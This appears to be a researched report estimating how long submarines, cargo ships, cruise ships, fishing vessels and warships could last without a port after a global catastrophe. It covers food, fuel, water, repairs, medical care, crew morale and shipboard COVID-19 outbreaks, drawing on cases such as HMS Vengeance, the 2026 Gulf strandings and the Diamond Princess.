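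The Vanguard class was not designed for patrols as long as those it now makes. Navy Leaders' *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record* (2025) cites media reports that the boats have storage for three to four months of food. Utley, who was a chef on HMS Vengeance, says its freezer holds only 90 days' worth, but tins, flour and rice can be stored elsewhere.

Turchin and Green use a NASA figure of 1.7 kg of food per person per day. At that rate, 140 people eat about 52 tonnes in 217 days, compared with 21 tonnes in 90 days. The extra 30 tonnes would add little to the weight of a 15,000-ton submarine, so the difficulty is finding space for it. Crews stack provisions along the corridors and in any spare corner, according to Popular Science's *Nuclear submarine returns from record-breaking 217 days underwater*.

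Lidovky.cz's Czech article *Britská ponorka vytvořila rekord 210 dní pod hladinou* is the only report of a shortage on the record patrol. It says the crew of HMS Vengeance went onto strict rations near the end because supplies were running out. It names no source for this, and it says the submarine returned after 210 days, a week before it actually did. This is weak evidence of a shortage, though one would be unsurprising on a patrol that overran.

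It is also unclear whether British submarines take on food during these patrols. Navy Leaders suggested that the crew on the 204-day patrol may have surfaced halfway through to resupply, which would have been unusual. According to Antena 3's *Un submarin cu rachete balistice, de 17.500 de tone*, HMS Vengeance stayed submerged for all 217 days, but the Ministry of Defence has not confirmed the length of the patrol or how the crew ate. Rationing alone could hardly explain a patrol that long, because stretching 120 days of food over 217 would leave everyone on 55 per cent of normal meals for seven months. The crew must have started with much more food than the designed load, or met a supply vessel on the way. If they met one, a submarine cut off from help could not stay out as long as the record suggests.

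Turchin and Green's best-known calculation is about a submarine that nobody has built: an Ohio-class boat with its missiles taken out and supplies put in their place. The boat carries 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each, or 1,416 tonnes in total. With a crew of 155 and 5 kg of supplies per person per day, the sum is:

1,416,000 kg ÷ (155 × 5 kg) = 1,827 days, or five years

The 5 kg includes food, clothing, medicines, spare parts and survival equipment. Turchin and Green think 2 to 3 kg might be enough, which would raise the total to between 8 and 12.5 years.

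But the calculation uses weight alone, and volume is the tighter limit. A Trident missile is about 13.4 metres long and 2.1 metres across, so it takes up roughly 46 cubic metres, and it is denser than water. Packaged food and equipment are much less dense. If they average half a tonne per cubic metre, the space taken up by 24 missiles would hold about 557 tonnes, which at 5 kg per person per day would last about two years instead of five.

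A plainer diet makes food much easier to store. Turchin and Green note that 600 grams of dry rice a day provides 2,100 kilocalories. For 155 people, a year of rice comes to:

155 × 0.6 kg × 365 = about 34 tonnes

A year's supply of rice would weigh well under the weight of one missile. Rice weighs about 0.8 tonnes per cubic metre, so the supply would also just fit into the space one missile occupies.

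People cannot stay healthy on rice alone. White rice has no vitamin C and little vitamin B1, so the crew would risk scurvy and beriberi, which killed many sailors in earlier centuries. The ration also provides only about 40 grams of protein. Vitamin tablets would supply the missing vitamins and weigh almost nothing, and replacing some of the rice with dried beans and cooking oil would provide much of what else is missing. The reactor provides plenty of power and water for cooking.

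British submarines may already have room for a year's reserve of food. Altman and Newdick report that the Vanguard class has 16 missile tubes but carries missiles in only eight. A year of rice for 140 people weighs about 31 tonnes and would fit in a single empty tube, if the navy could keep the rice dry and give the crew a way to reach it. Food therefore limits a patrol to a few months largely because navies plan to feed people well for only that long.

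### Repairs

If a submarine has enough food aboard, worn-out equipment becomes the main limit on how long it can stay out. Submarines normally go into dock every few years to have corrosion and marine growth removed. At longer intervals, they have a larger overhaul to replace many parts and, on some classes, refuel the reactor. Turchin and Green expect neither to be possible after a global catastrophe. Their judgement, which is not based on any trial, is that a submarine could remain viable for at most about five years without an overhaul in port.

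The estimate happens to match their figure for food, but the two limits are independent, so carrying more food would not make the pumps last longer.

Altman and Newdick's photographs show HMS Vengeance after seven months at sea, covered in brownish-green growth and streaked with rust. Many of the rubbery tiles that absorb sonar had come off, the gaps were corroded, and salt water had worn the masts. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, told Altman and Newdick that the boat's condition was the sign of a job well done.

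Some of this damage would matter less to survivors than to a navy. Missing tiles make a submarine easier to hear, which is a problem only if somebody is hunting it. Marine growth on the hull slows the boat, but survivors may not need speed. Growth inside the seawater inlets is more serious, because the reactor and the electrical plant need cooling water. Corrosion in seawater pipes is also dangerous, since the pressure at depth can turn a small leak into a flood, so a careful captain would keep an old boat shallow.

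Survivors could also put less strain on the submarine than a navy does. Turchin and Green suggest keeping it still, close to its port, to reduce wear on the engines. In many catastrophes it could float on the surface most of the time. Divers could then scrape the hull and clear the inlets, which nobody can do on a secret patrol. More spare parts and a metal 3-D printer would help too, but the crew would still need a dockyard to replace large components they cannot lift out themselves.

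A single serious fault could force a submarine home long before general wear does. The submarine due to relieve HMS Vengeance had to return to base soon after leaving, with a fault that its crew could not deal with alone. CND also cites an electrical fire aboard HMS Victorious, and a faulty depth gauge that let another submarine sink towards the seabed before the crew recovered control.

Even a small risk of such a fault adds up. If there were a 5 per cent chance in every hundred days of a breakdown that the crew could not repair or live with, the chance of getting through five years, or about 18 such periods, would be 39 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk, it would be 15 per cent.

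These rates are made up, and peacetime breakdowns probably overstate the danger, because a navy will bring a missile submarine home for a noise that might reveal its position or a fault in its weapons, and survivors could ignore both. Even so, five years looks closer to the most a crew could hope for than to a typical result, and the crew would do well to have a landing place in mind long before then.

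### Illness and injury

The crew would also have to do without hospitals. British and French missile submarines usually carry a doctor, while American submarines usually have a corpsman, a senior medic with extra training to work alone. Either one has a few assistants at most, a small treatment space and a limited stock of drugs.

A submarine's medical team can treat most infections and many dental problems, set simple fractures and stitch wounds. It has no scanner or blood bank, although it can take blood from other crew members. It probably couldn't treat cancer, a major heart attack or serious internal bleeding. Navies reduce these risks by screening recruits and keeping people with known illnesses ashore. Screening becomes less useful as the months pass, because people develop new conditions and those who need regular medicine use up the supply.

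On an ordinary patrol, a helicopter or small boat can collect a seriously ill sailor once the captain has surfaced the submarine or brought it close to a port. This gives away a missile submarine's position, so its captain has a reason to wait if the medic thinks the patient can be treated aboard.

Appendicitis is a useful test case because it strikes healthy young adults without warning and can kill them. On land it affects roughly one person in a thousand each year. At that rate, a crew of 140 on a 217-day patrol (83 person-years) has about an 8 per cent chance of at least one case. For 155 people over five years (775 person-years), the chance is 54 per cent.

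If a crew member with appendicitis couldn't be evacuated, the medic would probably start with antibiotics. In trials on land, most patients with uncomplicated appendicitis who took antibiotics avoided surgery for at least a year. If the antibiotics failed, somebody aboard would have to operate. In 1942, Wheeler Lipes, a medic with no surgical qualification, removed a shipmate's appendix aboard the American submarine USS Seadragon. He used bent spoons to hold the wound open, and the patient recovered.

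One death from appendicitis would not threaten the rest of the crew, but losing the only doctor or several of the people who can run the reactor might. A submarine carries a hundred or more people, but only a handful of them have certain skills, which are taught ashore. Crew members who expected to be out for years would need to start teaching one another these skills early.

### Sleep, mood and discipline

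Submariners work in shifts around the clock, without daylight. The crew of HMS Vengeance worked six hours at a stretch and slept up to nine to a cabin, according to Antena 3, which draws on BBC reporting. American submarines ran on an 18-hour day, out of step with the body's natural rhythm, until the US Navy moved to a 24-hour day in the 2010s.

24 Chasa's *Какво се случва с човешкото тяло след 217 дни, прекарани в подводница*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by the Daily Mail, lists the likely effects of seven months under water, including chronic tiredness, low mood, skin rashes, irritated airways and painful joints. Lamps that imitate daylight can help with sleep, and vitamin D tablets make up for the lack of sun. Lee Romer, a physiologist at Brunel University, says in the article that the hard part is getting enough exercise in such a small space to stay fit and strong. These are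 mostly general risks of confinement rather than results of medical checks on this crew.

After months of looking at things a few metres away, submariners can have trouble judging distances when they get home, and Antena 3 reports that navy doctors tell them not to drive for several days. Survivors coming ashore would have the same problem while finding a safe anchorage, handling small boats and looking for food.

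Seven months of routine service is a limited guide to how a crew would behave after a catastrophe. Utley, a former crew member who served on a record patrol, expects some of those aboard HMS Vengeance to develop serious mental health problems within a few years, though this is one person's prediction. Turchin and Green are somewhat reassured that they know of no case of mass psychosis on a submarine, which they credit to careful selection, good food, films and exercise equipment. But they also expect the strain after a catastrophe to be enormous, because most of the crew's relatives would be dead and nobody would know whether the crew would survive.

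Navies now deal with bad news partly by withholding it from crews. Families can send each submariner 120 words a week, and the submariner cannot reply. Officials read every message first and may remove anything upsetting. They could not hide the loss of all contact with home, because the crew would notice that the messages had stopped and the captain would have to explain why.

Crews today also know roughly when they will go home, and they serve under a clear chain of command backed by a government. After a catastrophe there might be no government, no pay and no court martial. Some of the crew would probably want to go home at once to look for their families, even if the captain thought it unsafe to land. A submarine takes many people to operate, so the captain could not easily carry on without most of the crew.

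The Royal Navy has had trouble with discipline even in normal conditions. In 2022, Sophie Brook, one of its first female submariners, described a "constant campaign of sexual bullying". According to Popular Science, the investigations that followed led the navy to dismiss, demote or otherwise discipline dozens of men. After a catastrophe, the women in a crew would usually be a small minority, unable to get away from the men and with nobody ashore to complain to.

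## How long surface ships could last without a port

A surface ship's crew can breathe outside air, so they don't face the problem that would kill a submarine's crew fastest. But nearly all surface ships burn fuel to run their lights, freezers, pumps and water-making equipment. How long that fuel lasts depends mostly on whether the ship keeps moving.

### Fuel

Fednav's data sheet *Federal Kibune* describes a bulk carrier that can carry about 36,800 tonnes and has tanks for 1,409 cubic metres of fuel oil, or about 1,340 tonnes. Fully loaded at 14 knots, the ship burns 27 tonnes a day, so full tanks would last about 50 days. Neptun's *Datasheet BC Emerald37* (2014) gives a similar ship a range of 16,000 nautical miles, or 48 days at the same speed.

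The Federal Kibune burns only 3 tonnes of fuel a day when idle in port. At that rate, full tanks would last almost 450 days.

A stopped ship still runs its generators, and usually a boiler, which heats the heavy fuel oil to make it thin enough to pump. IMO figures for a bulk carrier of 60,000 to 100,000 tonnes at anchor are 400 kilowatts for the generators and 260 for the boiler. With the study's fuel rates, the daily use is:

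(400 × 24 × 0.195 kg) + (260 × 24 × 0.34 kg) = about 4,000 kg, or 4 tonnes

A crew could manage on much less fuel. If they ran the same generator load for four hours daily on diesel, which needs no heating, they would burn about 0.3 tonnes a day. The freezers would probably stay cold between runs if the crew rarely opened them.

Ships can anchor only in fairly shallow water, which is usually near land. In mid-ocean a stopped ship drifts, and in a storm it tends to turn side-on to the waves. The crew would need enough fuel to run the main engine through bad weather, and more for the final trip to a landing place. Ten days at 14 knots would burn 270 tonnes of the Federal Kibune's fuel, a fifth of its full tanks, though going slower would use much less.

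### Fresh water

Cargo ships usually make fresh water by boiling seawater in a partial vacuum, using waste heat from the main engine. In the standard layout, the crew must shut this equipment off when the engine is below half power, according to *Fresh water generators* (2009) by the engine maker WinGD. A ship that stops to save fuel therefore cannot make water this way. Farad's *Fresh Water Generator* offers optional steam or electric heating for use when the engine is off. Reverse osmosis, the membrane method that some submarines use, needs only electricity, but some cargo ships have neither this equipment nor the extra heating.

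Bulk carriers can hold a reserve of several hundred cubic metres of fresh water. A 37,300-tonne ship designed by SDARI, a Chinese ship-design institute, has tanks for 310 cubic metres of fresh water and another 60 of drinking water. Bertling's *Kamsarmax Class* describes a larger bulk carrier, able to carry 81,669 tonnes, with tanks for 401 cubic metres.

TrustedDocks' *Fresh Water Treatment & Generation*, a trade directory page, gives 200 to 500 litres of fresh water per person per day as the usual allowance in ship design. At 200 litres, twenty people would empty the larger ship's tanks in 100 days, with most of the water going on showers, laundry and cleaning. At 20 litres each a day, enough for drinking, cooking and a little washing, the tanks would last 1,000 days.

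Rain would add to the water supply. The seven hatches on Bertling's ship have a combined area of about 1,700 square metres, so ten millimetres of rain puts 17 tonnes of water on them. Catching half of it would give the crew enough for three weeks at 20 litres per person a day.

### Food

Merchant ships carry enough food for the expected voyage, plus some margin. British rules (Maritime and Coastguard Agency, *MSN 1845 (M) Amendment 1 food and catering*, 2023) require the owner and captain to match food supplies to the number of people aboard and the length of the voyage, and to have the food inspected every week.

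Some owners provide little spare food. In one case reported to CHIRP, a confidential safety reporting programme, a ship had a month's food for a two-month passage and a planned stay at anchor. CHIRP's *Rationed food* says the company told the crew to ration it. The crew had not received wages for three months and could not buy more.

Wärtsilä's *Provision stores* gives planning weights of 1.5 kg of dry food, 1.4 kg of chilled food and 1.1 kg of frozen food per person per day, 4 kg in all. This total is more than twice the NASA figure that Turchin and Green used, and it includes the fresh fruit, vegetables and meat that a crew would lose first.

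### A bulk carrier with twenty crew

Suppose Bertling's ship has twenty people aboard and half-full tanks when the catastrophe happens. It sailed with sixty days of food, and half has been eaten. The crew stop the engine and drift.

- **Fuel:** about 1,290 tonnes, which at 4 tonnes a day lasts 320 days. Running a generator for four hours a day, the crew could get through the first year on the diesel alone.
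- **Water:** 200 cubic metres, which lasts 50 days at normal use and 500 days at 20 litres each.
- **Food:** 30 days of normal meals, or 50 days if everyone eats 60 per cent of the usual amount.

Food runs out first, by a wide margin. The crew could refill the water tanks by running the engine occasionally. With a 9,000-kilowatt engine, a day at half power burns about 19 tonnes of fuel, and by WinGD's formula the water-maker could produce up to 20 tonnes of water in that time, enough for another fifty days at 20 litres per person per day.

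If the ship were carrying grain, the crew's food supply would be limited by how long the grain stayed edible rather than by how much there was. The holds have 98,091 cubic metres of space, enough for about 75,000 tonnes of wheat. Twenty people each eating 0.7 kg of wheat a day, which provides about 2,300 kilocalories, would eat about five tonnes a year, so a full cargo would be more than 14,000 years' supply.

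Dry wheat keeps for years on land, but in a ship's hold, leaks and condensation can make it go mouldy much sooner. The crew could move a few tonnes of the driest grain into clean drums or an empty storeroom. They would also have to air the holds carefully, because shippers often use phosphine to kill insects in grain, and the gas has killed sailors. If the crew couldn't grind the wheat, they could boil it whole. Lack of vitamin C would become a problem within a few months, though sprouting some of the grain would supply a little.

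A ship carrying grain might last a year or two, limited by machinery, illness and lack of vitamins rather than by food. Most bulk carriers, however, have nothing edible in their holds. Grain and soybeans make up roughly a tenth of dry bulk cargo by weight, and much of the rest is iron ore and coal. One captain stuck in the Gulf in 2026 was carrying some 37,000 tonnes of fertiliser, according to The Week's *Life on board the ships stranded in the Persian Gulf*.

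A grain ship would matter most to people other than its crew, if they could find it, because its 75,000 tonnes of grain would feed nearly 300,000 people for a year.

### Tankers and container ships

By the IMO's figures, a very large oil tanker at anchor burns about 8.5 tonnes of fuel a day. Crude oil is a poor and dangerous substitute for proper fuel because it gives off flammable vapour, but a tanker carrying diesel could burn its cargo in its generators. At about 5 tonnes a day, 40,000 tonnes of diesel would last more than twenty years, which is longer than the generators would last. The crew would have no more food than anybody else, but a diesel tanker and a grain ship could supply each other with fuel and food.

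Container ships use more power. One that carries 8,000 to 12,000 standard containers burns about 12.5 tonnes of fuel a day at anchor, partly to cool refrigerated containers. Some of those hold meat, fish or fruit, and ordinary containers may hold rice, flour or tinned food.

The crew might know which containers are refrigerated without knowing exactly what is in the thousands of others. They could open the ones they can reach from the deck and walkways, but most are deep in the stacks, and large container ships usually have no cranes of their own. Even so, a single container holding twenty tonnes of rice could feed twenty-five people for 3.7 years at 0.6 kg each a day.

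### Cruise ships

The largest cruise ships carry about five hundred times as many people as a bulk carrier. Icon of the Seas can carry 7,600 passengers and 2,350 crew, according to Danfoss, which supplied parts for its water-making system. At Wärtsilä's figure of 4 kg per person per day, those 9,950 people need about 40 tonnes of food a day, as much as a bulk carrier's crew of twenty eats in sixteen months.

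Cruise ships usually restock at the end of each cruise, often weekly. A ship with two weeks of food left could make it last 23 days on 60 per cent rations. Many passengers would be too old or ill to go hungry safely.

A large cruise ship at anchor burns about 62 tonnes of fuel a day, according to IMO figures, fifteen times as much as the bulk carrier. If it has 2,500 tonnes aboard, that lasts forty days. Most of the power goes to air conditioning, kitchens, lifts and lighting, so the captain could cut consumption sharply. Making 20 litres of fresh water a day for each person aboard, at 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, takes less than 0.2 tonnes of fuel a day.

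Cutting power too far makes a ship hard to live on. In February 2013 an engine-room fire left the cruise ship Carnival Triumph without propulsion in the Gulf of Mexico, with more than 4,000 people aboard. Most of the toilets stopped working, and passengers dragged mattresses onto the decks to escape the heat and smell. Conditions became miserable within four days, even though the ship was under tow and receiving supplies from other vessels.

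A cruise ship would therefore have to land people, or find a very large supply of food, within a few weeks.

### Fishing vessels, and fishing from other ships

A distant-water fishing vessel can catch food for its crew and freeze what they don't eat. The IMO's figure for a fishing vessel's generators is 200 kilowatts, which takes about 0.9 tonnes of fuel a day. A boat with 300 tonnes aboard could drift for 340 days with only its generators running. At the 2.5 tonnes a day assumed earlier for a working crew of twenty-five, the fuel would last 120 days. But the crew would not need to fish at the commercial rate, because twenty-five people might eat 50 kg of fish a day, and a vessel that normally catches a tonne a day could catch enough for 20 days in one.

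Some of these vessels already stay away from port for a year or more, but they rely on tankers for fuel and on refrigerated carriers to bring food and take away the catch. Their long absences are therefore weak evidence of how they would cope alone.

Fuel would probably run out first, since hauling gear and freezing fish both need power, followed by bait, hooks or nets, depending on the fishing method. Diet is the other weakness. Lean fish such as cod has about 0.8 kilocalories per gram, so a person living on it would have to eat 2.5 kg a day, which contains about 460 grams of protein, more than the body can handle for long. Oily fish is much better, and adding rice or flour makes the diet workable. Journalists have documented deaths from beriberi on distant-water squid boats, where crews had access to fish but lived largely on white rice and noodles.

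Merchant ships carry almost no fishing gear beyond the set of tackle that international rules require in each lifeboat. Crews stuck in the Gulf in 2026 caught tuna, squid and largehead hairtail, according to Rediff's *Ships stuck in Persian Gulf for over a month* (2026). To get half its calories from lean fish, a crew of twenty would need about 25 kg of edible flesh a day, or perhaps 50 kg of whole fish, which would be hard to catch with handlines from a high deck. Fish gather under drifting objects, which would help, but most merchant crews could rely on fish only for protein and variety and would need other food for most of their energy.

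### Warships

Destroyers run out of fuel quickly. An American Arleigh Burke-class destroyer has a range of about 4,400 nautical miles at 20 knots, which it would cover in nine days. It also generates electricity with gas turbines, which burn more fuel than diesel generators for the same power. If the ship needs 2,500 kilowatts when stopped, it would burn 18 tonnes of fuel a day at the IMO's rate for gas turbines, so 1,300 tonnes would last about seventy days. Switching off the radars and weapons would make the fuel last longer. The ship typically loads several weeks of food for some 300 people.

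Nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, by contrast, would run out of food long before reactor fuel. The United States has about eleven and France has one. An American carrier's reactors run for more than twenty years on one load of fuel and can supply far more fresh water than the crew could drink. The roughly 5,000 people aboard would eat about 20 tonnes of food a day at Wärtsilä's rate. If the storerooms hold seventy days of food, rationing to 60 per cent would stretch that to 117 days. In normal operation, supply ships bring food and aircraft fuel every week or two. Without them, aircraft fuel would run out first, which matters to survivors mainly because helicopters are useful for inspecting a coast before anyone lands.

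During the pandemic in 2020, the American destroyer USS Stout spent 215 days at sea without a port visit, a US Navy record at the time. Supply ships met it throughout. The ship and crew could last seven months, but without those deliveries the fuel would have run out in the first few weeks.

The table assumes each ship starts with full stores. The bulk carrier's fuel capacity comes from Bertling, and the other stocks are rough assumptions. A ship caught halfway between restocking would last about half as long.

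| Ship | People | Fuel used when stopped, tonnes a day | Fuel lasts, days | Normal meals last, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bulk carrier | 20 | 4 | 650 | 60 |
| Very large oil tanker | 25 | 8.5 | 700 | 60 |
| Large container ship | 25 | 12.5 | 560 | 45 |
| Large cruise ship | 5,000–10,000 | 62 | 40 | 14 |
| Distant-water fishing vessel | 25 | 0.9 | 340 | 90, plus the catch |
| Destroyer | 300 | 18 | 70 | 45 |
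| Nuclear-powered aircraft carrier | 5,000 | None for the reactors | Years | 70 |

### Wear and repair

If a ship's crew can keep itself fed, machinery sets the next limit. Merchant ships usually have several generators, and each typically needs a major overhaul after 12,000 running hours or more. A ship with three, running one at a time, could go about four years before all three were due for overhaul. Lubricating oil, filters and injectors would probably run short before then. Stored fuel also deteriorates, because heavy fuel oil forms sludge and microbes grow in diesel that has water in it.

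Merchant ships normally go into dry dock about twice in five years. The IMO assumes that growth on the hull raises a ship's resistance by 9 per cent in ordinary service. Weed and barnacles build up much faster on a ship lying still in warm water, so after a year adrift a ship might be slower and burn more fuel when it got under way. Its crew can reach more of the hull than submariners can, and a surface ship does not have to withstand pressure at depth. A merchant ship whose engine has failed may float for years if it does not run aground.

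### When crews could not go home

The crew-change crisis of 2020 and 2021, when COVID-19 travel restrictions kept crews aboard, was the largest recent case of sailors staying on ships against their will. By late 2020 the industry estimated that about 400,000 seafarers were aboard past the end of their contracts, with a similar number at home waiting to replace them. International rules normally limit continuous service to about eleven months, but some seafarers had been aboard for 17 months or longer. The number working past their contracts fell in early 2021, then rose again that summer as the Delta variant spread.

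Crews reported exhaustion, anxiety and depression, and unions linked several suicides to the delays. Some ports also refused to let sick sailors ashore for treatment. The crews were still aboard because the ships kept trading, and the ships took on food, fuel and spare parts as usual. The crisis showed that most crews can keep a ship working for well over a year without leave, but not how long their stores would last.

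Abandoned ships come closer to a test of supplies. Legally, an owner abandons seafarers by failing to pay for their journey home, leaving them without necessary support, or cutting ties with them, which includes not paying wages for two months. *Seafarer abandonment crisis* (2026), from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), counted 6,223 abandoned seafarers on 410 ships in 2025, up from 4,726 on 312 ships the year before. The ITF reported 400 of the 410 cases to the joint database of the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the IMO. Better reporting may explain some of the rise from 20 ships in 2016.

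Most abandoned ships are in or near a port. IHRB's *Will new amendments to the 2025 Maritime Labour Convention advance seafarer rights?* describes abandoned crews as often stuck for months without wages, food or medical care, relying on charity to survive. Mohammed Aisha, a Syrian sailor, spent nearly four years aboard the MV Aman off Egypt, part of that time alone and without power. After the ship drifted aground near the shore, he survived by swimming to land every few days to buy food and charge his phone.

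### The Gulf in 2026

After war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel on 28 February 2026, traffic through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped, trapping about 20,000 seafarers on some 2,000 ships. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Launches Mass Evacuation of 11,000 Seafarers Still Trapped in Persian Gulf* that just over 11,000 were still trapped by 23 June. The IMO's evacuation moved about 136 ships and 2,900 people in four days before new attacks stopped it, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO: 400 Ships and 6,000 Seafarers Are Still Unable to Depart Persian Gulf*.

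The IMO's figure was about 6,000 people in late July, late August and October, when Cyprus Mail's *6,000 seafarers trapped as attacks deepen Strait of Hormuz shipping crisis* (2026) repeated it. Because the figure didn't change, it may be an old estimate rather than a new count.

Within three weeks, one ship had run out of water and asked a port for permission to dock, but the port refused. *Seafarers Trapped By Hormuz Crisis Face Growing Humanitarian Emergency* (Schuler, 2026) reports this second-hand, from a maritime expert who had heard it from a crew member. The account is consistent with how ships make water. An anchored ship has its main engine off, and crews avoid making drinking water close to shore, where the sea is often polluted. A ship expecting a port call may also have arrived with its tanks nearly empty.

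Rediff reported that by April some Chinese crews were collecting water from air-conditioning units for washing. The all-Indian crew of the tanker Auroura said they were short of food and fresh water (Pourahmadi and Vitores Moreno, 2026, *UN warns of ‘unprecedented’ crisis for seafarers in Persian Gulf*). After nearly three months, some sailors were down to one meal a day, usually rice or lentils, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 20,000 sailors stranded at sea as Hormuz crisis deepens*.

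Other crews managed better. *The Race To Rescue 8,000 Sailors Still Stranded Behind Hormuz* (Soon and Stapczynski, 2026) describes a tanker crew of 21 that had been stuck for more than 120 days. They ate together and sang karaoke, and their captain, Abhijit Chopra, spoke more of boredom and disappointment than of hunger. The Week reports that captains tried never to leave anyone alone, and that knives and other sharp objects were kept under tighter control than usual.

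Supplies kept coming from shore, though unreliably and at high prices. Rediff mentions mangoes at about $31 a kilogram, and Reuters journalists travelled on a boat delivering supplies to ships off the Saudi coast. The 25 seafarers killed by early November died in attacks, according to The National's *Safety elusive for shipping crews in Hormuz as death toll climbs* (2026). Because ships were resupplied, the Gulf case doesn't show that they can last eight months on their own stores. If anything, it suggests that the worst-supplied ships would be in trouble within three weeks, well short of the averages in the bulk carrier example.

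Some ships lasted by changing their crews, which would not be possible after a global catastrophe. Two container ships that Iran seized in April still had skeleton crews aboard more than seven months later, according to Independent en Español's *“Barcos fantasmas” llenan el estrecho de Ormuz*. The crews were doing basic maintenance while they waited to be replaced at the end of their contracts.

### Medical care

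Most merchant ships have no doctor. The Maritime Labour Convention, the main treaty on seafarers' working conditions, requires one only on ships that carry 100 or more people and normally make international voyages of more than three days. That covers cruise ships but almost no cargo ships. On a cargo ship, an officer who has taken a short medical course looks after the sick alongside other duties.

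The officer has a printed medical guide and a medicine chest, which normally contains painkillers, antibiotics, dressings, stitches, a few injectable drugs and medicines for common complaints such as seasickness and high blood pressure. For anything difficult, the officer contacts a doctor ashore by radio or satellite. The convention requires governments to provide this advice free at any hour. If the doctors ashore were dead, the officer could consult only the guide and perhaps a doctor on another ship within radio range.

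Warships have better medical care. A destroyer usually has a trained medic, and an aircraft carrier has doctors, a surgeon and an operating theatre. A cruise ship has doctors and nurses, but it also has the most patients. Many passengers take daily medicine and bring only enough for the trip and a few extra days. People who depend on insulin would start to die soon after it ran out.

Sailors may survive a heart attack, a stroke, a burst appendix or a bleeding ulcer if a helicopter can reach the ship, but without a port any of these could easily be fatal. A badly infected wound or tooth could easily be fatal too if the antibiotics had run out. Merchant sailors also work around heavy machinery that can crush or burn them.

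A small crew may go a long time without such an emergency. At the appendicitis rate used earlier for submarines, a crew of twenty has a 2 per cent chance of a case in a year, while on a cruise ship with 9,950 people the expected number of cases in thirty days is 0.8. But a bulk carrier has only three or four engineers, and losing one could leave nobody aboard who knows how to repair the generators.

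## Whether being at sea keeps a pandemic out

Distance from land protects a crew from an infectious disease only while nobody aboard has it. A respiratory virus can spread to most of a crew within a few weeks, including the engineers and the medic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the virus reached crews on cruise ships, warships, fishing vessels and at least one missile submarine. In the cases that investigators could explain, either somebody had boarded with the infection or the crew had met people from the shore.

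### How infection gets aboard

On 20 January 2020, a passenger with a cough joined the cruise ship Diamond Princess in Yokohama, Japan. He left in Hong Kong five days later, and doctors there diagnosed him with COVID-19 on 1 February. The resulting outbreak infected 712 of the 3,711 passengers and crew, according to *Mechanistic transmission modeling of COVID-19 on the Diamond Princess cruise ship* (Azimi, Keshavarz and colleagues, 2021). *COVID‐19 outbreak on the Diamond Princess Cruise Ship in February 2020* (Tokuda, Sakihama and colleagues, 2020) reports thirteen deaths.

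A ship that leaves port with a healthy crew can still pick up an infection later. A harbour pilot, the local expert who guides ships in and out, may spend hours on the bridge with the captain. Dock workers, inspectors and suppliers come aboard in port, and relief crews often fly in through several cities.

The South Korean destroyer Munmu the Great sailed in February 2021 after its crew had quarantined. None of them had been able to get vaccinated before leaving, according to The Maritime Executive. Over four months later, the ship anchored and the crew met civilians at a place the defence ministry has not named. The ministry's investigators think the infections began there, between 28 June and 1 July, as Stars and Stripes (2021) reports. The Korea Times (2021) says the first sailor fell ill one day after a four-day port stay. Of the 301 people aboard, 271 eventually tested positive, and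 all of them recovered.

The outbreak on the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle is the best documented outbreak on a warship. In *Investigation of a COVID-19 outbreak on the Charles de Gaulle aircraft carrier*, de Laval, Chaudet and colleagues (2022) studied everyone aboard as a single group. They interviewed crew members by phone using a standard questionnaire, used the whole crew's test results, and compared viral genomes from 51 early samples.

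The first sailor developed symptoms on 28 February 2020, two days after a port call in Cyprus. In mid-March the ship stopped at Brest, where 97 per cent of the personnel went ashore, some to bars and others to meet relatives from all over France. The samples fell into five genetic groups, which suggests several separate introductions, nearly all of them from within France. The carrier also served as an airport for the ships sailing with it, so people kept arriving while it was at sea.

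Vaccination did not keep the virus off ships either. Servies, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Notes from the Field*, describe an outbreak on an American warship that followed a port visit to Reykjavik in July 2021. About 350 people were aboard, and more than 98 per cent of them were vaccinated.

### Why it spreads so fast

Sailors sleep close together, eat in crowded rooms and share air that the ventilation may renew only slowly. On the Charles de Gaulle, sailors who said they always kept their distance had odds of infection about half those of sailors who rarely did. Officers, who ate in a less crowded mess, had about 40 per cent lower odds than sailors who used the busy self-service mess. People who worked on the flight deck, where the outbreak began, had four times the odds of those who worked elsewhere.

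de Laval and colleagues also found the virus's genetic material in the air-conditioning filters, though they did not test whether it could still infect anyone. The ship had no isolation ward with its own ventilation. While the crew closed the bars, held fewer meetings and kept apart, each infected person passed the virus to between one and two others. After the captain's restrictions ended on 30 March, that number rose to almost three.

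The ship reported an outbreak on 7 April, 39 days after the first sailor developed symptoms. Many cases had looked like ordinary colds. The virus stopped spreading once about 65 per cent of the crew had caught it, probably because too few susceptible people were left.

Azimi and colleagues ran a computer model of the Diamond Princess outbreak with 21,600 combinations of assumptions and kept the runs that reproduced the daily case counts. In those runs, people caught more than half of the infections by inhaling small airborne droplets. The result depends on uncertain estimates of how much virus people give off, but it fits the French findings about crowding and slow air renewal.

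*An outbreak of covid-19 on an aircraft carrier* (Kasper, Geibe and colleagues, 2020) gives one of two quite different infection rates for the American carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt. The researchers followed the whole crew of 4,779 for at least ten weeks. Nose-and-throat swabs found the virus in 1,271 of them, or 27 per cent, and more than three-quarters of these had no symptoms when they tested positive. One crew member died.

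In *SARS-CoV-2 Infections and Serologic Responses*, Payne, Smith-Jeffcoat and colleagues (2020) also tested blood for antibodies, which remain after an infection has cleared. Of 382 volunteers from the same ship, 62 per cent had a current or past infection. The swab figure of 27 per cent is probably too low because swabs miss people who have recovered. But 62 per cent may be too high, because the volunteers may have had more exposure than the average sailor. Among volunteers who shared sleeping quarters with a known case, 66 per cent had caught the virus, compared with 36 per cent of the others.

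| Vessel | People aboard | Known infections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond Princess | 3,711 | 712 | 19% |
| USS Theodore Roosevelt | 4,779 | 1,271 | 27% |
| Charles de Gaulle | 1,767 | 1,148 | 65% |
| Seattle fishing vessel | 122 | 104 | 85% |
| Munmu the Great | 301 | 271 | 90% |
| Echizen Maru | 61 | 57 | 93% |

The two lowest shares are partly due to help from land. The Japanese authorities confined the Diamond Princess's passengers to their cabins and took people who tested positive to hospital. Public health staff could not properly isolate the crew, however, because crew members shared living quarters and had to keep working, as *Use of US Public Health Travel Restrictions during COVID-19 Outbreak* explains. The US Navy moved 4,059 of the Theodore Roosevelt's crew ashore, according to Seapower (2020). A crew with no port to turn to should expect a share closer to those of the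 other four vessels.

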